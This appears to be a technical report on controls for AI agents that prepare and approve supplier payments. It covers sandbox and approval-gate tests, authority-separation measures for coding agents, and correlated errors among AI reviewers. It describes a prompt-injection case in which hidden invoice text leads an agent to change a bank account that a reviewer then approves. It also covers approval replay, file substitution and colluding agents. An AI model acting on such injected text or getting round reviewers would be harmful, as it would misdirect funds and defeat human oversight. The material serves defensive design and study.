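| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

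The content check works as in the payment example. It didn't help against disguised attacks, because a disguised command doesn't change after approval. But it raised the number of alterations and misused approvals that were blocked from 19 to 28 out of 31.

The check exists because an earlier version of the system fingerprinted the description of the action but not the file that would run, so an attacker could get approval for one file and substitute another. In tests with real execution, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file. None of the seven ran after Jing fixed the flaw.

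Approvals were also reusable at first, and the system blocked only 77.8% of replay attempts. After each approval was limited to one use, it blocked all of them. Jing found both flaws by running attacks, not by reviewing the design. The reusable approval was easy to miss because the log entry for each decision looked normal. A payment company should therefore try to reuse an approval in a test environment rather than assume that a "single-use" label in the specification is accurate.

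As in the prompt-only experiment, the headline attack figures count a request for confirmation as permission, so they tend to overstate the risk. They record what the system permitted, but usually not what then happened on the computer. The improvement over instructions alone still looks large, but the prompt-only experiment used fewer cases and is not a matched comparison.

### What the sandbox added

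Much of the final improvement, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox rather than the rules or approvals. Jing warns against crediting the architecture with protection that the operating system provides.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave, because Jing did not run every case in the real one. A partial check used 94 disguised commands. Of the 66 that gave a usable result in the real sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect. The nearly identical percentages confirm the model less than they appear to, because the model also predicted five effective attacks among the 94 commands, and none of them was among the five that Jing observed. One reason is that the model assumed a sandbox that blocks writing would also block deletion, which the real one did not always do.

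A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox matters. Jing ran 88 of the commands both with the real sandbox on and with it off. The sandbox blocked 45 commands (51.1%) that ran without it, and no command ran only with it on.

The refusals of harmless tasks also came from the sandbox. The gate refused none of the 54, but six (11.1%) failed because of mismatches such as the gate's rules allowing work in a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked. Matching the two sets of limits would probably lower this rate, which is imprecise because there were so few tasks (the 95% interval runs from 5.2% to 22.2%).

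These results apply only partly to payments. A sandbox cannot detect a wrong account number, so the company should not expect the same drop in successful attacks. The results on altered actions are more relevant, because a changed account number is the same kind of problem as a substituted file. Jing's gate is also ordinary code, so the experiment did not test whether a reviewer agent approves the right actions.

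### Keeping the log complete

Investigators need a log that links each payment to the agent that proposed it, the user that agent acted for, the approval, the fingerprint and the result. The agents must not be able to edit the log. Control AU-9 in SP 800-53 calls for protecting audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion.

A log can also lose records without anyone tampering with it. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also damaged, and the software silently skipped malformed lines when it read the log.

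Jing fixed the losses by making each program lock the file, write the whole record at once and wait until the disk had stored it. No records went missing in repeated tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. That delay hardly matters for supplier payments, which can wait a few more milliseconds.

Common methods of detecting tampering may not reveal that a record was never written to the log. In a hash chain, for example, each record contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so the chain breaks if a record is deleted but not if the record was never added. The company can look for missing records by comparing the log with the bank statement, because every outgoing payment should have a draft, an approval and an execution record.

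Missing records can also weaken approvals. In Jing's system, the executor checks the log to see whether an approval has already been used, so if the record of the first use is missing, it could accept the same approval again. A payment service is safer if it marks the approval as used and records the payment in one database operation that either succeeds or fails as a whole.

### Agents that cooperate

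Jing's threat model includes an agent that fully controls what it proposes but excludes collusion between agents, which is a serious omission for a system with a preparer and a reviewer. The supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that METR investigated attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Biometric Update's report on Kantara, the agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another.

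Tying a token to one machine makes a copied credential useless, but the reviewer can help the preparer without sharing its token. If both agents follow the same hidden instruction, the reviewer will approve the payment to 7731 with its own credential. Every check described so far will pass, because the fingerprint matches, the approval has not been used before, and the proposer and approver are different identities.

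A fixed rule that refuses any account missing from the supplier register would still stop this payment, because no approval can override the rule. The company could also require an employee to confirm payments above a certain amount. A false invoice from a registered supplier for less than that amount would be stopped only if the reviewer noticed it.

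## How to measure whether a reviewer is really needed

Even if a payment service rejects every order that lacks the reviewer's approval, someone may be able to move the money another way, such as through a batch upload or an administrator's page. Inspecting the approval function would not reveal these routes. With AuthorityLens, Chen and colleagues' method, the evaluator instead picks an outcome, such as the supplier receiving the money, and works out which participants could bring it about by any route.

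### Outcomes and the groups that can achieve them

The evaluator first lists outcomes and specifies for each what is protected, the starting conditions and a test for completion. The test could be "48,000 euros has reached the supplier's account", but not "The preparer calls the payment tool", because the call might fail and another tool might make the same payment.

For each outcome, the evaluator looks for groups of principals that can achieve it without anyone else, assuming that any reviewer in the group approves. A group is minimal if it would fail without any one of its members. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of a bank where a case handler compensates clients:

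- The handler has no access to payments, so no group can compensate a client.
- The handler can pay directly, so the only minimal group is the handler alone.
- The handler can only request payments and a reviewer can only approve them, so the only minimal group is the pair.

If the second bank hired a reviewer to read every payment, the minimal group would still be the handler alone, because the handler could pay without the reviewer. A reviewer may therefore be busy and have a full log of decisions even though the system doesn't require their approval.

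Only people and AI agents count as principals. A policy gate affects which groups succeed but isn't a member of any group. An approval counts only if someone has to give it each time. For example, an employee who once authorised all payments under 1,000 euros is not a participant in later payments under that limit.

One configuration can also cover many situations, and the number of principals an action requires is the size of the smallest group that can complete it in any of them. If the payment service skips the review whenever the reviewer is offline, a payment requires only one principal, even if the reviewer is online almost all year.

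### The three measures

Let *N* be the number of outcomes on the list and *K* the number that at least one group can achieve. For each achievable outcome *x*, let *g*(*x*) be the size of the smallest group that can achieve it. The first measure, System Authority, is the share of outcomes that the system can achieve:

*K* / *N*.

The second, Authority Separation, is the average number of principals that an achievable outcome requires:

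(1 / *K*) × Σ *g*(*x*), summed over the achievable outcomes.

The third, Principal Authority, describes one participant *p*. Let *g*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal group for *x* that includes *p*. The score is

(1 / *N*) × Σ 1 / *g*(*p*, *x*), summed over all outcomes,

where an outcome adds zero if none of its minimal groups includes *p*. A principal therefore earns 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two.

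Chen and colleagues use the smallest group because an extra route with more reviewers doesn't reduce what a principal can do. Suppose a principal can achieve something with one partner and then gains a second route that needs two. Averaging the routes would lower its score from 1/2 to 5/12, although it can still do everything it could before. The scores measure what each principal can do, so they don't have to add up to 1.

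### A payment system with four outcomes

Suppose the company lets the preparer maintain the supplier register. Paying an invoice requires both agents, either agent can read the ledger, and neither can delete the log.

| Outcome | Minimal groups | Smallest size | Preparer earns | Reviewer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Preparer with reviewer | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Preparer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
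| Read the ledger | Preparer; reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the log | None | – | 0 | 0 |

The measures are then:

- System Authority: 3/4.
- Authority Separation: (2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4/3.
- Preparer's authority: (1/2 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.
- Reviewer's authority: (1/2 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.375.

A reviewer can keep the same score even when the company can pay invoices without it. Suppose the finance director can pay any invoice alone using an emergency login. There are now two minimal groups for payment, the director alone and the two agents together. The required number falls from 2 to 1, but the reviewer's score stays at 0.375 because the two agents still need each other when they use their own route. A reviewer is necessary for an outcome only if it belongs to every minimal group, so the company should keep the full list of groups as well as the averages.

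### How control of the bank details defeats the review

The preparer reads hidden text in invoice 2207 saying that the supplier has changed banks. Without needing approval, it replaces the supplier's account in the register, which ends in 1148, with one ending in 7731. It then drafts a payment of 48,000 euros to the new account.

The reviewer works as the company intended. It fetches the order, the delivery record and the register entry for itself, finds that they agree, and approves. The approval is tied to the complete payment order, including account 7731, so the service sends the money there. Even a fixed rule against paying accounts outside the register does not stop the payment, because 7731 is now in the register.

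The payment still required two principals, as the table shows, but the preparer alone controlled the record that the reviewer relied on. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) proposes that a payment should be checked against records the requester does not control, a principle this system breaks. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested ways of tying an approval to a specific action and reported a related limit, that approval cannot stop effects that policy already allows. Here, the policy allowed the register edit.

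The company could require the reviewer's approval for changes to bank details. Authority Separation would then rise to 5/3, and both agents would score 0.5. But if the reviewer relied on the same invoice to judge the change, the hidden text or a forged letter could deceive both agents.

A better solution is to let only an employee change bank details, after phoning the supplier on a number already on file. The preparer's score falls to 0.375 and the employee scores 0.25. Authority Separation stays at 4/3, because one principal can still make the change alone. The average is therefore the same whether or not the hidden text defeats the system. Only the scores and groups for each participant show the difference.

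### The study of 599 outcomes

Chen and colleagues applied AuthorityLens to 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. They wrote Agent-599, a list of 599 outcomes in seven themes. The largest, with 146 outcomes, covers files and their contents. Others include granting access to a database, deploying software, and changing business records.

The researchers read the source code of fixed versions of the three products to find the possible routes, then carried out the operations in simulated environments with synthetic credentials. For each outcome, they used the same completion test on every product. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so the results show whose approval a system needs, not how well reviewers decide.

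| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | One principal | Two principals | Three principals | Average required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, reviewer agent approves | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
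| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |

Codex's Full Access mode removes the file and network boundaries, according to OpenAI. It adds only two outcomes, a password change and a group activation, each in a session that is already running. Its main effect is that the 279 outcomes, out of 597, that required a second party in the other two modes no longer require one. The main agent's score rises from 0.764 to 1.000. A company that turns on Full Access to avoid approval prompts therefore also removes every required second party.

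The figures for the two reviewed modes are identical, which fits OpenAI's description of Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing most files with the built-in editing tool, but the agent keeps the shell, which can change the same files, so a user who picks Plan to prevent changes does not get that protection. Plan and Build can achieve exactly the same 537 outcomes, and in both modes a single agent can achieve each of them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes Plan as a set of permission rules plus a reminder inserted into the context.

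Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, but it removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes drops from 552 to 76. Average required participation is lower than in Default mode (1.092 against 1.857) because most of the remaining outcomes only involve reading, which needs no approval. Comparing averages is therefore misleading when one configuration can achieve far fewer outcomes than the other.

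Gemini CLI's optional model review adds an AI reviewer after the fixed permission rules and before any user confirmation. The reviewer's approval doesn't replace the user's, so 473 outcomes that needed the agent and the user in Default mode now need the reviewer as well. Only 11 outcomes still need just the agent, because it completes them before the review stage. Required participation rises from 1.857 to 2.837, while the set of achievable outcomes stays the same.

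In Yolo mode, where the user confirms almost nothing, the rise is about the same size but probably matters more, because the AI reviewer is the only second party for 534 outcomes. If the reviewer approves a bad action, no one else has to approve it.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the products. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini CLI without a sandbox, for example, and a company could configure any of the three differently.

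### Adding an agent without adding a check

Adding an agent to a system can produce authority replication, where the new agent can do alone what another agent could already do alone, or authority separation, where the new agent's participation becomes necessary for an action. The table applies Chen and colleagues' comparison to a single outcome, changing a supplier's bank details.

| Design | Minimal groups | Scores for this outcome | Principals required |
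|---|---|---|---|
| Preparer can make the change | Preparer | Preparer 1 | 1 |
| A second agent gets the same permission | Preparer; second agent | Preparer 1, second agent 1 | 1 |
| A reviewer must approve the change | Preparer with reviewer | Preparer 1/2, reviewer 1/2 | 2 |

The second and third designs both have two agents, but only the third adds a check. In the second, an attack using hidden text succeeds if it takes over either agent, so adding an agent arguably made the company less safe.

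Replication happens easily when agents start other agents. In Codex, an eligible sub-agent inherits the main agent's permissions, approval policy and choice of reviewer. Each sub-agent therefore has the same score as the main agent, 0.764 in the reviewed modes and 1.000 under Full Access, however many there are. Sub-agents send their approval requests to the same reviewer rather than to the agent that started them, so the main agent doesn't act as a check on them.

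A developer can avoid some of this by giving a sub-agent narrower permissions. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains how to make a custom agent, such as a code reviewer, read-only. It also says that Codex reapplies any sandbox and approval choices the user made during the session, even if the custom agent's file sets different defaults. So a user who switches the session to full access might also widen the access of a reviewer that the developer meant to be read-only. The company should check the permissions of the running reviewer, not just its settings file.

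According to OpenCode's documentation, by contrast, a sub-agent uses its own configured permissions, and the parent's permissions control which agents the parent may launch. These controls did not prevent replication in the study. The Explore sub-agent, whose job is to look through code, could achieve all 537 outcomes alone because it had access to the shell. An agent in Plan mode could also start a Build-type sub-agent that had the editing tool its parent lacked.

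*Harness Engineering* reports that OpenCode's sub-agents inherit their parent's prohibitions, which seems to conflict with that last finding. The two studies may have covered different versions or different kinds of prohibition, so a company that relies on inherited prohibitions should test them in the version it runs.

Replication can also be partial. In Gemini CLI's Default mode, one built-in sub-agent, Generalist, matched the main agent's score. Another, Investigator, could achieve only 69 reading outcomes, and a third, which looks up documentation, could achieve none.

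*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions at every delegation and rechecking authorisation at each privileged action. Under this approach, an orchestrator that starts a second payment preparer would let it draft payments but not edit the register. Neither preparer could pay an invoice without the reviewer, so adding the second would increase capacity without removing the check.

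*L3M* (2026) describes a harness for agents that extend themselves, with separate agents for building and running a program. The builder can't run the finished program, and the runner can't change it. An agent can also grant permissions to agents it starts, but never to itself.

That last rule would not be enough for payments if the preparer could start an agent with approval rights. AuthorityLens might not expose this problem, because it treats every newly started agent as a separate principal and doesn't normally count the act of starting one. A preparer and an approver it started could therefore count as two principals, even if the preparer's instructions determined the approver's answer.

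### A reviewer with powers of its own

Codex's reviewer agent scored 0.457. If it could only approve or refuse, it would have earned 1/2 for each of the 279 reviewed outcomes, giving a score of 0.233, the same as the user's when the user approves. The rest comes from 134 outcomes that Chen and colleagues found the reviewer could achieve alone:

(134 + 279 / 2) / 599 = 0.457.

Of the 134 outcomes, 104 involved reading. Another 27 changed something already running, such as a terminal or a database connection. The other three involved login records or an environment that already had administrator rights.

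The reviewer's read-only profile restricts only changes to files. In one test, the reviewer used an open database connection to roll back another step's uncommitted changes, which altered the outcome in the database without writing to a protected file.

The main agent could also achieve all 134 outcomes alone, so the reviewer's powers did not reduce the number of principals needed for any outcome. But they increase what an attacker can gain by taking over the reviewer, which is a real possibility because Codex's reviewer reads tool outputs. This is another reason to give a read-only database account to a payment reviewer that searches a live database.

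### Overlooked routes, equal weights and careless reviewers

An evaluator who misses a route can make a system look better separated than it is. Suppose the preparer in the four-outcome example also has a batch upload that skips the review. Paying an invoice then requires one principal instead of two, and Authority Separation falls from 4/3 to 1. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the required number for each outcome as an upper bound. They also found ways around the command checks in Codex and OpenCode and reported them privately to the developers. Even when those checks are bypassed, a sandbox could still make a second party necessary.

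Finding another dangerous route can also raise the average. If the company learns that the two agents can delete the log together, Authority Separation rises from 4/3 to (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.5.

Ruling out every route is especially difficult when an agent has a shell. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) cites an argument, based on Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can verify whether an agent's behaviour has a given non-trivial property for every possible input. An engineer can still inspect a small system with fixed functions. If each payment agent has only three or four narrow tools and no shell, listing the routes to the bank is manageable.

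The measures also depend on which outcomes the evaluator lists. Chen and colleagues give every outcome equal weight, so reading a ledger counts as much as sending 48,000 euros. Splitting "pay an invoice" into ten outcomes, one per supplier, would raise Authority Separation in the example from 1.33 to 1.83 without any change to the system.

Chen and colleagues allow for other weights. If the company weighted making a payment and changing bank details at 0.4 each, and reading the ledger and deleting the log at 0.1 each, the preparer's score would rise from 0.625 to 0.7 and the reviewer's would fall from 0.375 to 0.3. The weights are a judgment about harm, so the company should choose them before it calculates the scores. The company also needs its own list of outcomes, because only two of the 599 outcomes concern business commitments such as placing or cancelling an order.

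Finally, AuthorityLens counts a careless reviewer the same as a careful one, so three reviewers that all make the same mistake count as three. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* describes three strong models that are all deceived by the same forged invoice email. If all three had to approve a payment, AuthorityLens would put the required number at four, including the preparer, but one forged email would be enough to get the payment through.

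Giving a reviewer the power to overrule an agent can make decisions worse. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested two models in two synthetic settings and found that reviewers with this power sometimes corrected the agent's decision and sometimes corrupted it, at rates that varied substantially. Giving the reviewer an explicit menu of actions eliminated the harmful changes for only one model, which then also declined to make useful corrections.

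## When the reviewer is the same model

A payment can require the reviewer's consent even if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the preparer. Suppose the reviewer has its own credential, context, tools and machine but runs on the same model weights as the preparer. If the preparer misreads an ambiguous delivery note as confirming that the goods arrived, the reviewer may well misread it the same way, and the payment will then go out with all the required approvals.

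### The chance that both miss

Suppose two reviewers check each draft and either can block it, so a wrong payment gets through only if both miss it. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be their miss rates. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss is *m*₁*m*₂. In general, it is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)),

where *r* is the correlation of their misses. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) defines this correlation in the standard way, as the covariance of two reviewers' failures divided by the square root of the product of their variances. The formula is that definition rearranged. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, a reviewer's variance is *m*(1 − *m*), and the covariance is the chance that both miss minus *m*₁*m*₂.

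With two miss rates of 10%, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both miss | Wrong payments per 1,000 wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

If each reviewer catches 90% of wrong drafts and *r* = 0.5, each catches only 45% of the wrong drafts the other misses. If their miss rates differ, *r* can't reach 1, because the drafts both reviewers miss can't outnumber the drafts the better reviewer misses.

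The same arithmetic applies to a preparer and a single reviewer. Suppose each of them, working alone, would wrongly conclude that a payment is due on 2% of invoices. Out of 10,000 invoices, the preparer drafts 200 wrong payments. If the errors are independent, the reviewer passes four of them. If the errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5, it passes 102, even though it would score 98% on a test of ordinary invoices.

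Measured correlations fall between these extremes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each of six AI reviewing systems found. The correlation between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. If each reviewer missed 10% of errors, the chance that both would miss the same error would be between 2.8% and 5.9%, roughly three to six times the 1% expected if they were independent. These figures are averages over the planted errors, and an attacker who can choose the error will look for one that both reviewers miss.

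### Why more copies soon stop helping

Suppose a model has a blind spot, so every copy of it misses the same 5% of wrong drafts. Each copy also misses about 5.3% of the remaining wrong drafts at random, for a total miss rate of 10%. Two copies together miss 5.3% of all wrong drafts. Ten copies still miss 5%, because they all share the blind spot.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyzes a chain of checks mathematically. If the checks are independent, each one multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by the same factor, so the remaining errors shrink exponentially. If the checks partly share blind spots, the errors shrink much more slowly. In one version of the mathematical model, they shrink only as a power of the number of checks.

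Using models from several developers helps less than the number of developers suggests. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges from seven families that, because of shared errors, amounted to only about two independent votes. By the usual formula, *k* equally correlated votes are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between any two votes. Nine votes are therefore equivalent to about two when *r* is about 0.44.

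### The 1986 experiment on independent programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

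Working from the same specification, nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

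The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The test statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

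About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared ones were generally harder to spot. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so having students in different places did not prevent them.

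Knight and Leveson offered two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one person and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, adding a reviewer at the end of a careful process is less useful, because the errors that remain are the ones another reviewer is most likely to share.

The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were fairly short and mostly written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately.

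### Shared mistakes in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

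This percentage matters directly for a reviewer that works out the answer itself and compares it with the draft, although it is not the *r* in the formula. Such a reviewer passes a wrong draft only if it makes the same wrong choice. If the two agents match an invoice to different wrong suppliers, the comparison reveals the error.

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had different developers and architectures. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 for a shared company. Models from different companies can also be very similar. One Google model and one from Writer gave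 the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Let *c* be the observed share of such questions and *e* the share expected by chance. The starting point for their measure is

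(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

If the two models actually coincide on 91% of questions, the result is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, which matches the *r* = 0.5 row in the table above. Goel and colleagues' full measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but correcting for accuracy still left a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the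 questions.

Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that newer ones have since surpassed, and neither shows what causes the similarity. Still, they suggest that using two of the best available models does not reliably produce independent errors.

### Self-preference in a fresh context

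Khullar and colleagues found that a model judges its own action more leniently when the action appears in one of the model's earlier turns. A related bias, self-preference, can remain even when the model reviews in a separate context. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can recognise their own text and tend to favour it.

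A judge may score its own work highly because the work is better, so a high score alone doesn't prove bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with a reference judgment of their quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

A model could favor its own answers because their style is familiar or because it makes the same mistakes when reviewing as when answering. Kim and colleagues observed the second cause when they used models as judges. A judge marked a wrong answer correct if it would have given that answer itself, so it overrated weaker models, often especially those from its own developer. Hiding the author's name from the reviewer doesn't address either cause.

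A payment draft that contains only a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference has little writing style that could bias the reviewer. The preparer's written explanation has much more, which is another reason to withhold it until the reviewer has reached a verdict. Withholding it doesn't help if the preparer and reviewer both make the same mistake, such as misreading a discount clause.

### Ten models from 2026 as reviewers

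*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests whether current coding models can catch errors that another agent has already let through. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 programming requests, and an agent has to implement each request on top of the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests by the original developers determine whether each step works, but the agent never learns the result.

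For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models had submitted all of these implementations as finished. The researchers paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model wrote them.

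The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41 to 58% of the correct implementations. Cuadron and Gupta summarise each reviewer with Youden's index, which equals 1 − *m* − *d* for miss rate *m* and false denial rate *d*. No model scored above 0.15, which is close to the score of 0 for a reviewer that can't tell correct implementations from wrong ones.

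This is a harder test than most reviewers face because it excludes every error that the author noticed and fixed, though those errors no longer need a reviewer. The result may be less discouraging for payments, where a reviewer can check an account number against a register instead of predicting how a program will behave.

The ten models also tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten failed on 16% of the chains. If their failures were independent, we would expect this on fewer than one chain out of 280. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the overlap to particular requests that are hard for every model, an explanation similar to one of Knight and Leveson's.

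### Six ways to make errors less alike

The remedies change different things, and some leave most of the shared errors in place.

| Remedy | What becomes less alike | What may still cause shared errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in a fresh context | Framing and leniency towards the model's own turn | Everything the model learned in training | Another call and less background |
| Same model with a different prompt | Criteria and order of checks | Everything the model learned in training | Writing and testing prompts, possible false denials |
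| Another developer's model | Some training data and methods | Common training data and cases that are hard for all models | A second supplier and possibly a weaker reviewer |
| Model trained for review | Response to the kinds of error in its examples | Gaps in the base model | Verified examples and retraining |
| Rule-based check | The method, since no model judges | Wrong records and wrong assumptions in the rules | Covers only what someone foresaw |
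| Human | Experience and ability to make outside enquiries | The same forged or confusing documents | Time and attention |

**Fresh context.** A model can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it is looking at its own answer. A 2025 study by Tsui, cited in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades*, suggests the second cause accounts for many missed errors. The 14 open models it tested missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors during self-checks, but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

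Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a much smaller benefit. The experiment planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all by Claude Opus 4.6. Song scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. The same model scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that produced the work, a difference that was not significant. The fresh session also didn't include the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. Reviews in both settings found largely the same errors. A fresh context is easy to set up and worth having, but it does little to catch errors that come from the model's training.

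**Different prompt.** *Semantic Quorum Assurance* lists shared prompts among the causes of correlated failures, so varying them should help somewhat. One prompt could tell the reviewer to start from the delivery record, and another to look for an earlier payment of the same invoice. This works for checks that the model can do but might skip. A model that misunderstands how a credit note affects the amount due will probably do so under both prompts.

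Song also tested pairing the original model with GPT-5.4, a model from another developer. One fresh review by each model together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by the original model found 64 (42.7%). The two models' misses were still correlated, with an *r* of about 0.31. The original model found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found.

Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The original model's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, compared with GPT-5.4's 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. Song's study is a single-author preprint, nobody checked its automatic scoring by hand, and the records for the original model's reviews are incomplete.

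Which reviewer did better also depended on the material. GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% on the tutorials, against 24.5% for the original model in a fresh session, but on code the original model scored slightly higher, 40.7% against 37.2%. A different model also has gaps in its knowledge. Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from other developers' models to such gaps. In most of these, the model claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist.

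When a different reviewer is less capable, its weakness can outweigh the benefit of its independence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest reviewer in Song's study, scored between 24.0% and 27.0%, no better than the original model checking itself. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from a weaker reviewer more directly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original or a rewrite as the final version.

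| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke 13 correct solutions and fixed only three wrong ones. No combination with a reviewer did better than Claude alone. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's draft added about $0.25 and 74 seconds per problem, and having GPT-5.5 review its own draft added $0.12 and 29 seconds.

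A payment reviewer that can only approve or reject can't do this kind of damage. Adding one as a second reviewer never raises the joint miss rate, so a company might accept a weaker model from another developer if it can tolerate the extra false denials. The company should measure both error rates before deciding, because Xiang and colleagues tested only one pair of models on self-contained problems.

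Training a reviewer model on past payment errors can teach it to notice things that a general model overlooks. But if it starts from the same base model as the preparer, it probably still misses many of the same things. On the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture raised agreement on errors by 7.6 percentage points.

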